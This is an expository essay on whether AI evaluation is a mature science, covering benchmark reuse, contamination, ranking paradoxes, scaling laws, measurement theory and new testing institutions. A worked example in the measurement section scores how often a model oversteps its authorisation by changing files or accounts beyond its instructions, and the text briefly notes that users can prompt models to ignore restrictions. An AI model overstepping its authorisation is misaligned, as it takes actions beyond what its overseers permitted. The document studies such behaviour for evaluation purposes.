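Recht takes the argument furthest, writing in *Benchmarking Culture*, on his blog argmin, that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation". He added that he meant this as a description, not a complaint. He describes a successful paper as one showing that a method can predict one thing from another on data other researchers consider difficult. He regards a paper claiming that something *cannot* be predicted as invalid, because somebody will soon change the rules slightly and predict it.

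That asymmetry matters for safety because testers of dangerous AI often need an upper limit on what a model can do, which is the kind of negative claim Recht distrusts.

### Why reusing a test should ruin it

Benchmarks rely on the holdout method. A researcher collects examples with known answers and divides them at random into a training set and a test set. She may use the training set however she likes. She then runs the finished model on the test set and counts the correct answers. The test examples are a random sample and had no influence on the model, so the score is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on new examples of the same kind.

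One test set can even serve many models, provided that their makers finished them all without seeing any test results. For k such models and n test questions, a standard result in probability (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

of the model's true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Testing more models costs very little.

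The guarantee fails once researchers use the scores to decide what to try next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a test score, the model becomes dependent on the test data. The model's leaderboard score can then keep rising while its true performance stays the same.

As an extreme case, suppose a team that knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test with 10,000 true-or-false questions. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The team reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote across all the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, but the team would still score 50% on a new one. The error is 10 points, while the formula for models fixed in advance allowed 2.3.

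Statisticians therefore recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers, and each paper may reflect many unreported trials. By the textbook account, so much reuse should have made its leaderboard worthless.

### What happened when researchers made new tests

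In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new ImageNet test sets by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set.

Although the scores fell, the order of the models barely changed. If years of reuse had inflated the original scores, the later models, whose developers had the most past results to learn from, should have lost most of their advantage on new images, but their gains carried over in full. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder than the original ones, and that reuse had done little to inflate the original scores.

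Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen then tried a much harsher comparison. They built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings on CIFAR-10 also largely agree with those on ImageNet, despite the difference in scale.

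These experiments provide the best evidence for the view, but they are limited because ImageNot tested designs rather than particular trained models. A research laboratory choosing which design to develop can apply the result directly. The result is less useful to a hospital, which buys one trained model and will not retrain it on its own scans.

Researchers still can't fully explain why reusing test sets did so little harm. One plausible reason is that most researchers, unlike the team with the random answer sheets, change a design because they expect the change to help in general, and use the test mainly to see whether they have beaten the previous best. Hardt says the field got away with neglecting the theory "mostly by sheer luck".

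### Rankings hold up better than scores

Hardt (2026) concludes from this evidence that benchmarks mainly produce a ranking of models, a central claim of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The scores themselves do not replicate, even between similar datasets.

The claim affects how a benchmark should be built. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when labellers are unreliable, the best policy for comparing models is to collect only one label for each example. Most people would instead ask several labellers and take the majority answer.

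Suppose a benchmark designer can afford 3,000 labels for yes-or-no questions, that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that two models are truly right 90% and 85% of the time. The designer could label 3,000 questions once each or 1,000 questions three times each:

| | 3,000 questions, one label each | 1,000 questions, majority of three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 10% | 2.8% |
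| Expected score of the better model | 82% | 88% |
| Expected score of the weaker model | 78% | 83% |

The single labels make the scores 7 or 8 points too low, but they shrink the gap between the models only from 4.7 points to 4. The chance error in that gap is more than one and a half times as large with 1,000 questions as with 3,000. The 3,000-question benchmark is therefore better at showing which model is ahead, even though its answer key is worse.

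Building a test this way works well for choosing between models but poorly for deciding whether a model is good enough. A regulator who required 85% accuracy would reject the better model on the first benchmark and accept it on the second. Even in its strongest form, Hardt's argument supports using benchmarks only to compare models, not to judge whether one meets a fixed standard.

### When models have practised the task

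The ImageNet results depended on every competitor training on the same data, which is no longer the case. Language models train on huge collections of text, mostly from the web, and outsiders seldom know what they contain. One developer may have included thousands of exam-style questions while another included few. The first developer's model can then score higher on an exam because it has had more practice, even if the other model would do better with equal practice.

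Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data. Practising on similar questions breaks no rule, and developers may do it because they want their models to answer such questions well. In a 2024 study they examined openly available models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and on a benchmark of school mathematics. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When they gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, most of that advantage disappeared.

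They also propose this additional training, known as fine-tuning, as the fix. If model P scores 70 and model Q scores 60, but P scores 75 and Q scores 78 after the same amount of fine-tuning, then Q was the better learner and had received less of this training beforehand. The comparison doesn't require training either model from scratch.

The repair measures a model's potential, but many buyers need to know how well a model performs without further training. A company that will use P as it comes should prefer the model that scores 70 today, whatever the reason for its lead. Potential matters more to a laboratory choosing a model to develop further, or to anyone worried about what an attacker could do by retraining an openly released one. Fine-tuning also requires access that developers of leading commercial models often do not give to outsiders.

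More recent evidence from coding tests suggests that the problem persists. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of fixing faults in software. OpenAI said that gains on the test increasingly reflected how much a model had encountered it in training. Its audit found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes, so the scores were affected by contamination as well as practice. Giving every model the same fine-tuning cannot correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers keeps its advantage.

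### Combining many tasks into one ranking

ImageNet tested models on one task. Developers now promote language models as able to do almost anything, so benchmark makers combine results from many tasks into a single ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, with each task's ranking of the models as a ballot. A well-known weakness of elections is that a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

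Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and ranks models by their average place across them. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads. Then someone adds a weaker model, C.

| | Before C enters | After C enters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Average place of A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average place of B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average place of C | – | 2.6 |

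Adding C puts B ahead of A, even though neither A nor B has changed. C wins no tasks and comes last overall, but it pushes A from second place to third on two tasks. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in the same way.

The ranking can reverse because the tasks rank A and B differently. If A had beaten B on all five tasks, adding another model could not have put B ahead, but then one task would have been enough to compare them. According to Hardt, making the tasks more varied unavoidably makes the ranking more sensitive to changes that should not matter.

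Averaging the scores instead of the places keeps C from affecting the order of A and B, since their averages do not involve C. But the order then depends on which tasks the makers included and how widely scores vary on each. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives an example from RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average, ahead of models built specifically for robots. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. If the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that Astra was weak at, a different model might have come first.

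For example, a lead of 2 points averaged over 42 tasks is 84 points in total, so two more tasks on which the leader trailed by 50 points each would erase it. Someone buying a robot to insert tubes into a rack should therefore ignore the average and look at the precision tasks. For a single narrow task like this, the older, simpler kind of benchmark still works well.

### A field with one way of knowing

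Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking made AI research faster, but object that it displaced other ways of judging methods. In the 1990s, machine-learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. A method could earn credit for learning from little data even if its final accuracy was unremarkable. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves. As larger networks kept getting the best scores, researchers also became much less interested in whether anyone could explain a method or whether a simpler one would do.

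When a record benchmark score is the surest way to get published, a cautious researcher adjusts the current top-scoring model. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable".

AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well that biologists regard the contest task as essentially solved, but Koch and Peterson note that biologists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended putting performance ahead of understanding. He said that researchers who use only methods they can explain are like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are elsewhere.

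LeCun's defence is persuasive as long as the tests are good. If a bridge engineer's load test is faulty, the engineer can still calculate roughly what the bridge will bear. AI developers who discover that a benchmark has leaked into the training data have no comparable theory for working out what the score should have been. They can build another benchmark, but that is getting harder.

One proposal is dynamic benchmarks, to which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress with such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Another proposal is to have AI models grade other models when the work is too advanced for human graders. Hardt warns that these judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias with the help of some human grades, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction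 helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

### Where the view's defenders now stand

In his book, published on 6 October 2026, Hardt argues that benchmarks need a proper scientific basis to remain useful, and that the way they now shape training makes it difficult to compare language models directly. Quanta Magazine summarises his view as being that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He still thinks comparison can be made to work, but he no longer assumes that language-model rankings have the stability of the ImageNet years.

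Recht is more doubtful. He thinks people now judge generative AI as they judge other consumer products, by their own experience and by what they are willing to pay for, and that "no leaderboard will help us do that". Judging this way may be enough for a company buying a writing assistant, which can try several and cancel the ones it dislikes. It is not much use to a developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon, because customers can judge the model only after its release.

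## The view that AI lacks the concepts and theory of a mature science

Other researchers accept that benchmarks can show which of two methods did better, but think a mature science needs more. AI researchers have no agreed meaning for words such as "reasoning" and no general theory of why their systems work. On this view, developers can learn little from a test score about cases nobody tested. AI researchers themselves first made this complaint fifty years ago.

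### Names that claim too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) placed his field "on the border of respectability". He ridiculed habits such as the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

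McDermott also mocked researchers who list the faults of a program's first version as though they had already written the second. Ireson-Paine points out in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that this discourages anyone else from doing the work. McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself and expected that other fields had faults just as bad, so his essay is poor evidence that AI was worse than neighbouring fields.

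*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the point to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. A score of 90% on a reading-comprehension benchmark shows only that the model answered 90% of those questions correctly, which would be clearer if the benchmark were called "Test G0034". Concluding that the model can read a contract requires further evidence, which is again the problem of construct validity. Names for behaviour can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's phrase "model laziness", for stopping short when a task gets hard, suggests a motive that nobody has shown the model to have.

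The renaming test rules out inferring an ability from a program's name, but it does not show that the program lacks the ability. If anatomists called a region of the human brain G0034, the name would not suggest intelligence either, but the region would work as before.

### What the papers left out

*A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Paul Cohen, 1991) covered 150 of the 160 papers from the 1990 conference. One reader classified the papers, leaving out ten that he did not understand or could not fit into the scheme. Of the 150, 89% gave at least one example, but only 42% described trials beyond it. Some form of analysis appeared in 69%, 30% demonstrated performance, and only 17% stated a hypothesis or prediction.

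Cohen found two groups of researchers who rarely combined their methods. Model-centred researchers analysed algorithms and usually tried them on abstract puzzles. System-centred researchers built large programs for realistic tasks.

| | Model-centred papers | System-centred papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some analysis | 79% | 43% |
| Demonstrated performance | 30% | 22% |
| Stated expectations, or probed or reported surprising or negative results | 22% | 11% |

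The people building the most realistic systems were therefore the least likely to state their expectations or analyse their results. Only eight papers combined the two approaches. Five of them stated expectations or followed up their results, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The survey also relied on one person's judgement, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. Cohen did not count proofs about an algorithm's worst-case running time as predictions, because they don't show how often the worst case occurs. Counting them would have raised the 17%.

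Benchmarks have since made demonstrations of performance routine, so that part of Cohen's complaint is out of date, but the shortage of hypotheses lasted longer. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (Meaningness, 2018), former AI researcher David Chapman wrote that many papers still just applied one type of program to one type of task and reported the percentage correct. He compares this to noting that today's squid is bigger than the last one, which may be true but becomes science only when somebody uses it to test a general idea about squid.

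A week later Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which criticised four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what had caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing technical terms with misleading everyday meanings. In one example, researchers had credited a series of gains in language models to new network designs, but an older design did better when another team tuned it with equal care. The paper's examples show that these habits existed at leading venues, but not how common they were.

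In a 2018 survey of 400 papers from two major AI conference series, Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo checked how many of the details needed to repeat a study each paper documented about its method, data and experiment. No paper documented all of them, and the average was 20% to 30% in each of these three areas. Gundersen and other colleagues later tried to repeat 30 highly cited studies for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, published in 2025. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared data alone.

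These results support Donoho's case for sharing code and data. They also show its limits, because outsiders cannot repeat the training of a leading commercial model if its developer publishes neither.

According to Chapman, one reason hypotheses are so rare is that AI borrows its standards of progress from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle, and these standards often conflict. A better translation program may be good engineering even if nobody learns anything general from it. A proof that an algorithm finds the right answer may be good mathematics but useless as AI if finding the answer takes a trillion years. A demonstration succeeds as spectacle if it excites people. Chapman thinks that AI cannot settle on one of these standards and that researchers have to judge which ones suit a given project.

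This is a fair defence of a researcher who offers a useful tool without a hypothesis. But a company that says its model cannot help someone make a weapon is making a factual claim, and it needs scientific evidence for that claim whatever other aims its researchers have.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at the main machine-learning conference for a paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had "become alchemy". He granted that alchemy had worked, since alchemists found ways to make medicines, dyes and glass. He said alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted systems that influence health care and public debate to be built on something better.

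One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers and speeds up training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in the range and spread of the numbers each layer receives. Rahimi doubted that anyone really understood this explanation. The next year Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. When they added noise that made the shifts worse, the networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The accepted explanation was apparently wrong, though engineers had used the method successfully for three years.

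Yann LeCun replied to Rahimi that working devices have often come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before a full theory of flight. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for years because they lacked a theory for them, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

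The field's later history supports LeCun on the question of progress. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) blamed AI's slow progress on the lack of a method for quickly generating, testing and discarding theories, like the one particle physicists use. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest the following year, and rapid progress followed without such a method. This suggests that a missing theory is not enough to hold a field back.

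LeCun's examples are less reassuring about safety. Steam engines ran for more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, and exploding boilers killed many people both before and after that date. Inspections and construction rules did much to make boilers safer. This history suggests that a technology can become reasonably safe before its theory is complete, but also that early success doesn't prove safety and that someone has to test for it.

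### Three kinds of rigor

The word "alchemy" covers several complaints. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) separates them into failures of conceptual, epistemic and operational rigor.

Nguyen finds that AI lacks conceptual rigor, meaning clear and consistent terms. One collection lists about 70 definitions of intelligence. Nguyen does not expect anyone to merge them into one, and describes intelligence as a set of features that vary by degree, including learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency. This description explains some disagreements about how intelligent AI systems are. Researchers who examined GPT-4 in 2023 called it an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, while LeCun said that current systems were less smart than a house cat. The researchers were impressed by the breadth of GPT-4's abilities, and LeCun was thinking of planning and knowledge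 of the physical world.

People also disagree about what counts as "understanding". Some attribute it to any system that performs well enough, while others require the right internal processes or a connection to perception and action. So two people could accept every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

Epistemic rigor is the extent to which researchers produce reliable scientific knowledge, and Nguyen judges it by reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Deep learning does comparatively well on reproducibility because researchers can copy code, data and models exactly. But reproducing a score does not ensure that the conclusion drawn from it can be reproduced. Suppose a team reports that method A beats method B by 3 points, and a second team reruns both programs and gets the same gap. The second team then spends as long adjusting B's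 settings as the first team spent on A's, and B scores higher.

The field is weaker at prediction. Researchers know, for instance, that more computing power tends to improve performance and that a network retrained on new data may forget what it learned earlier. These predictions mostly apply to closely related settings, whereas the same theory of gravity covers a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Researchers have no general way to tell in advance when an input differs enough from the training data to make a model unreliable. They also cannot reliably predict or prevent adversarial examples, such as images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model confidently wrong.

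Nguyen also finds serious gaps in explainability, although incomplete explanations alone would not set AI apart from medicine or neuroscience. A doctor can often trace a problem to an organ, a type of cell or a molecule. When a neural network makes a mistake, researchers often cannot tell whether the cause lies in a few artificial neurons, the interaction of many layers, the training data, the training procedure, or some mixture of these. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace behaviour to particular parts of a network, but several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them only after observing it.

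Deep learning is strongest in operational rigor, which covers testing and reliable performance in use. Nguyen argues that reliable performance rests on theory in most engineering, but "substitutes for" theory in AI. Developers compete on benchmarks, connect models to dependable tools such as calculators, and train them further on human judgements of good and bad answers. Nguyen thinks even this work is incomplete, because models still invent facts, users can still prompt them to ignore their restrictions, and methods of control have not improved as fast as the models' abilities.

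Nguyen's history also shows that a system can be explainable but unreliable. Earlier AI programs followed explicit rules, and researchers could trace exactly why they gave each answer, yet the programs failed outside carefully controlled settings.

Nguyen thinks operational rigor may be enough to build more capable systems, but that preventing them from causing catastrophic harm requires clearer concepts and better scientific understanding, because it depends on knowing whether a model will keep its intended objectives outside its training conditions. These are judgements drawn from a wide literature rather than measurements, and Nguyen does not specify what level of rigor would make a release acceptable.

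### Laws that predict without explaining

Scaling laws are the best reply to the charge that deep learning researchers cannot predict anything. A scaling law relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, to the resources used in training. A simple version is

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.05 for language models. With that value, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The loss falls by 11% whether the original model was small or large.

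A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Because this numerical prediction could easily have failed, its success is much better evidence of maturity than the general expectation that larger models will score higher.

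But an 11% reduction in loss does not show whether a model has learned to plan an experiment or will stay within its authorisation, and these matter more to a deployment decision than the loss itself. Developers also train models further after the stage these laws describe, partly to change the models' behaviour. Researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares scaling laws to the early laws of physics, including Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The comparison is a good one, partly because Boyle's law has limits. It fails when a gas is close to becoming liquid, which experimenters discovered by testing gases under those conditions, before Johannes van der Waals explained it in 1873. A developer training a model larger than any before it is relying on a scaling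 law at a size nobody has tested.

### Whether a theory is forming

Simon and his 13 co-authors think a theory is on its way and propose to call it "learning mechanics". Some of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training they can describe completely with equations. Other evidence comes from imagining networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Researchers can use this second approach to work out how to adjust the best training settings for a small model to suit a large one. Simon and his co-authors also cite regularities such as scaling laws, and similar patterns that appear in networks with different designs and tasks.

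They are optimistic partly because deep learning is easy to measure. An experimenter can record every weight in a network at every step of training, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They think the obstacle is the complexity of the training process, since none of it is hidden from the experimenter.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that current understanding is "primitive" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also draws on physics, but cautions that the random noise in training need not lead to the kind of equilibrium that standard physical models describe. The mathematics of those models may therefore have to be changed before it applies to deep learning.

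Progress towards this theory would help developers design and train models sooner than it would help them decide whether to release one. Simon and colleagues want to predict averages and other broad features of learning, and they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any one molecule will go, but a regulator worried that a model might give one disastrous answer faces a problem more like predicting the path of a single molecule. Simon and colleagues' goals include firmer foundations for safety work, and they hope to support research on the internal mechanisms of particular models, but the theory has not yet achieved either.

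### From missing theory to distrust of scores

Chapman uses the dishwasher to show why explanation matters to a buyer. Suppose someone in the 1950s who has never heard of a dishwasher watches an advertisement in which a pile of dirty dishes becomes a stack of clean ones. She might imagine a robot with two arms, and reasonably expect it to vacuum the floor and make the bed as well. Once she learns that the machine is a box that sprays hot water, she knows it can't do those other chores, even though it cleans glasses better than she can.

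The argument against relying on scores is that a test covers a limited number of cases, and users will meet others. To extend the result to those cases, we need some reason to think they resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. A theory could identify those ways, but deep learning has no theory that does so reliably. On this view, a score gives no assurance beyond the test, so a developer should not use it to justify a release.

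Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set full of cows in fields would not have revealed the problem, and without knowing what the classifiers had learned, their makers had no particular reason to test them on beach photos.

Random sampling, however, can extend a result without theory. A hospital could apply the logic of the holdout method by testing a model on 1,000 scans drawn at random from its own records. The result would carry over to its other scans as long as its patients and equipment stayed much the same, even if nobody knew how the model worked. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. The lack of theory is a much stronger objection to published benchmarks, which are seldom random samples of anyone's actual work. It is also a strong objection when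 people search for failures on purpose, since attackers do not choose prompts at random.

Repeated experience can help too. The ranking of ImageNet models held across several changes of test set before anyone could fully explain why, which gave researchers some reason to expect it to hold across another. But that experience covers only the kinds of change that researchers have tried.

The argument's final step, that a model with doubtful scores should not be released, does not always follow. The hospital could use the model only on scans like those used to test it, though a company offering a general-purpose model to the public has little chance of restricting its use in this way.

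A lack of theory can also lead people to underestimate a system. In 2018, Chapman expected machine learning to produce a stream of useful software, much as dishwasher technology led to other appliances, but doubted that it would lead to anything more general. A single language model can now translate, write programs and solve research-level mathematics problems, which is a wider range than his comparison suggests. Underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it when a developer is trying to show that it lacks a dangerous ability.

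## The views that measurement can mature first, or that each decision needs its own evidence

Some researchers share these doubts about scores but would address them without waiting for a theory of deep learning. One group thinks AI measurement can improve ahead of theory, as the measurement of heat did. Another thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the field is mature, because a score can be good evidence for one decision and worthless for another.

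### Thermometers before thermodynamics

People used thermometers for more than two centuries before physicists agreed on what temperature was. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes how the instruments, which were poor at first, improved without that agreement. According to the notes, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

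Makers later settled on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. But thermometers that agreed at both points could still disagree in between, depending on the liquid inside:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could look up the true temperature to see which liquid was right. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, you need to know how the liquid expands as it warms, and to find that out you need a thermometer you already trust. AI testers face the same circular problem. They want to infer an ability from a score, but they can't check the rule that connects the two without some other way of knowing the ability.

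In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to check thermometers independently by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80 degrees, a mixture that should have been at 40 by his calculation read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc chose mercury because it came closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which the chemist John Dalton disputed. The choice of instrument therefore depended on a theory of heat that nobody could yet confirm or rule out.

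Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, which he called comparability. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault chose air thermometers for high temperatures, and his reasoning assumed little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time.

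Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. NYU's notes trace the steps from bodily sensation to instruments that showed only hotter or colder, and then to numerical thermometers. People first trusted the instruments because their readings broadly agreed with sensation, and later used them to show where sensation was wrong. Even Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus, where their errors hardly mattered.

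The concept of temperature changed along with the instruments. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and experimenters then corrected their gas thermometers to match it.

AI researchers can run Regnault's test today without knowing how a model works. A model should get the same score on two versions of a benchmark built the same way. ImageNet did not pass, because models ranked in the same order on the new test sets but got different scores. Thermometry was in roughly the same position when instruments could show only whether one thing was hotter than another.

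### From a loose word to a score

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw three lessons from fields such as medicine and transport: tests must track performance in real use, testers must keep revising what they measure and how, and someone must fund the institutions that do the testing.

Car safety illustrates the second lesson. The industry first blamed drivers for accidents, so the remedies were driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to the car's "crashworthiness", beginning with seat belts. European regulators later extended the idea to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. At each stage people had a usable measure, and they learned what to measure next from its failures.

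The first lesson also applies after release. Doctors used a database of reported side effects to find that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. AI testing had little of this breadth when Weidinger and colleagues wrote. They cite a count, now nearly three years old, in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system.

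Their programme treats an AI system as a black box and studies its behaviour in particular settings, so it doesn't need a theory of neural networks. It still needs more modest theories about what is being measured, and these must be stated so that a test could prove them wrong.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2024) adapt a measurement framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. Testers begin with a background concept, meaning everything people associate with a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument based on that definition, and apply the instrument to get measurements. They also question the result of each step and go back if they find a problem.

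Take staying within authorisation, one of the qualities on which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's bar.

1. **Background concept.** A lawyer may think of permission, a security engineer of access rights, and a user of not being surprised.
2. **Definition.** Suppose the testers settle on this: a model oversteps if it changes anything outside the files and accounts named in its instructions without asking first. Reading a colleague's calendar is then acceptable, but editing it is not.
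3. **Instrument.** They write 200 office tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that breaks the rule, record every action, and give graders written instructions.
4. **Score.** The model oversteps in 14 tasks, or 7%.

Now suppose the graders disagreed about ten other tasks, in which the model emailed a colleague to get missing information. The definition does not settle whether sending an email "changes" anything. If the testers decide that it does, the rate rises to 24 out of 200, or 12%. The same behaviour would then be within a 10% limit under one definition and over it under the other, so outsiders learn very little if a company publishes the rate without the definition.

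Some concepts need more than one kind of measurement. Weidinger and colleagues divide "misinformation" into whether a model's statements are true, whether people believe them, and how they spread. Testers can check truth from the model's output, but measuring belief requires experiments with people, and measuring spread requires studying the wider system. A model could do well on accuracy and still be a problem if its few errors are unusually convincing.

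### What institutions have built

Governments have begun to build some of the institutions that Weidinger and colleagues ask for. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* dates the change of name and mandate to a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025.

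The members' early agreement was modest. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, lists eight points, including that testers should state their objective in advance, report uncertainty and make their methods repeatable. It leaves open how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

In July the network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Testers following it start with the purpose of the evaluation, define the construct, and then justify the choice of benchmark as a measure of it, a sequence close to Wallach's. But the guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out most tests of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools), attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps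 human users, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so ten governments have agreed on much of how to produce a score but not yet on what anyone may conclude from it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, early in the year. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful where judgements are subjective or people take part. In a separate report, NIST urges testers to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results. It has also published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

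ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a more practical effort, which since July has let developers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps hidden to reduce the risk of contamination. Participation is voluntary, and the three initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, is a draft four-stage method for organisations to assemble tests that suit their own goals.

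The most relevant draft for weapons risks is the newest. On 24 November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency opened a consultation that runs until 22 February. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as a web search. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use for AI.)

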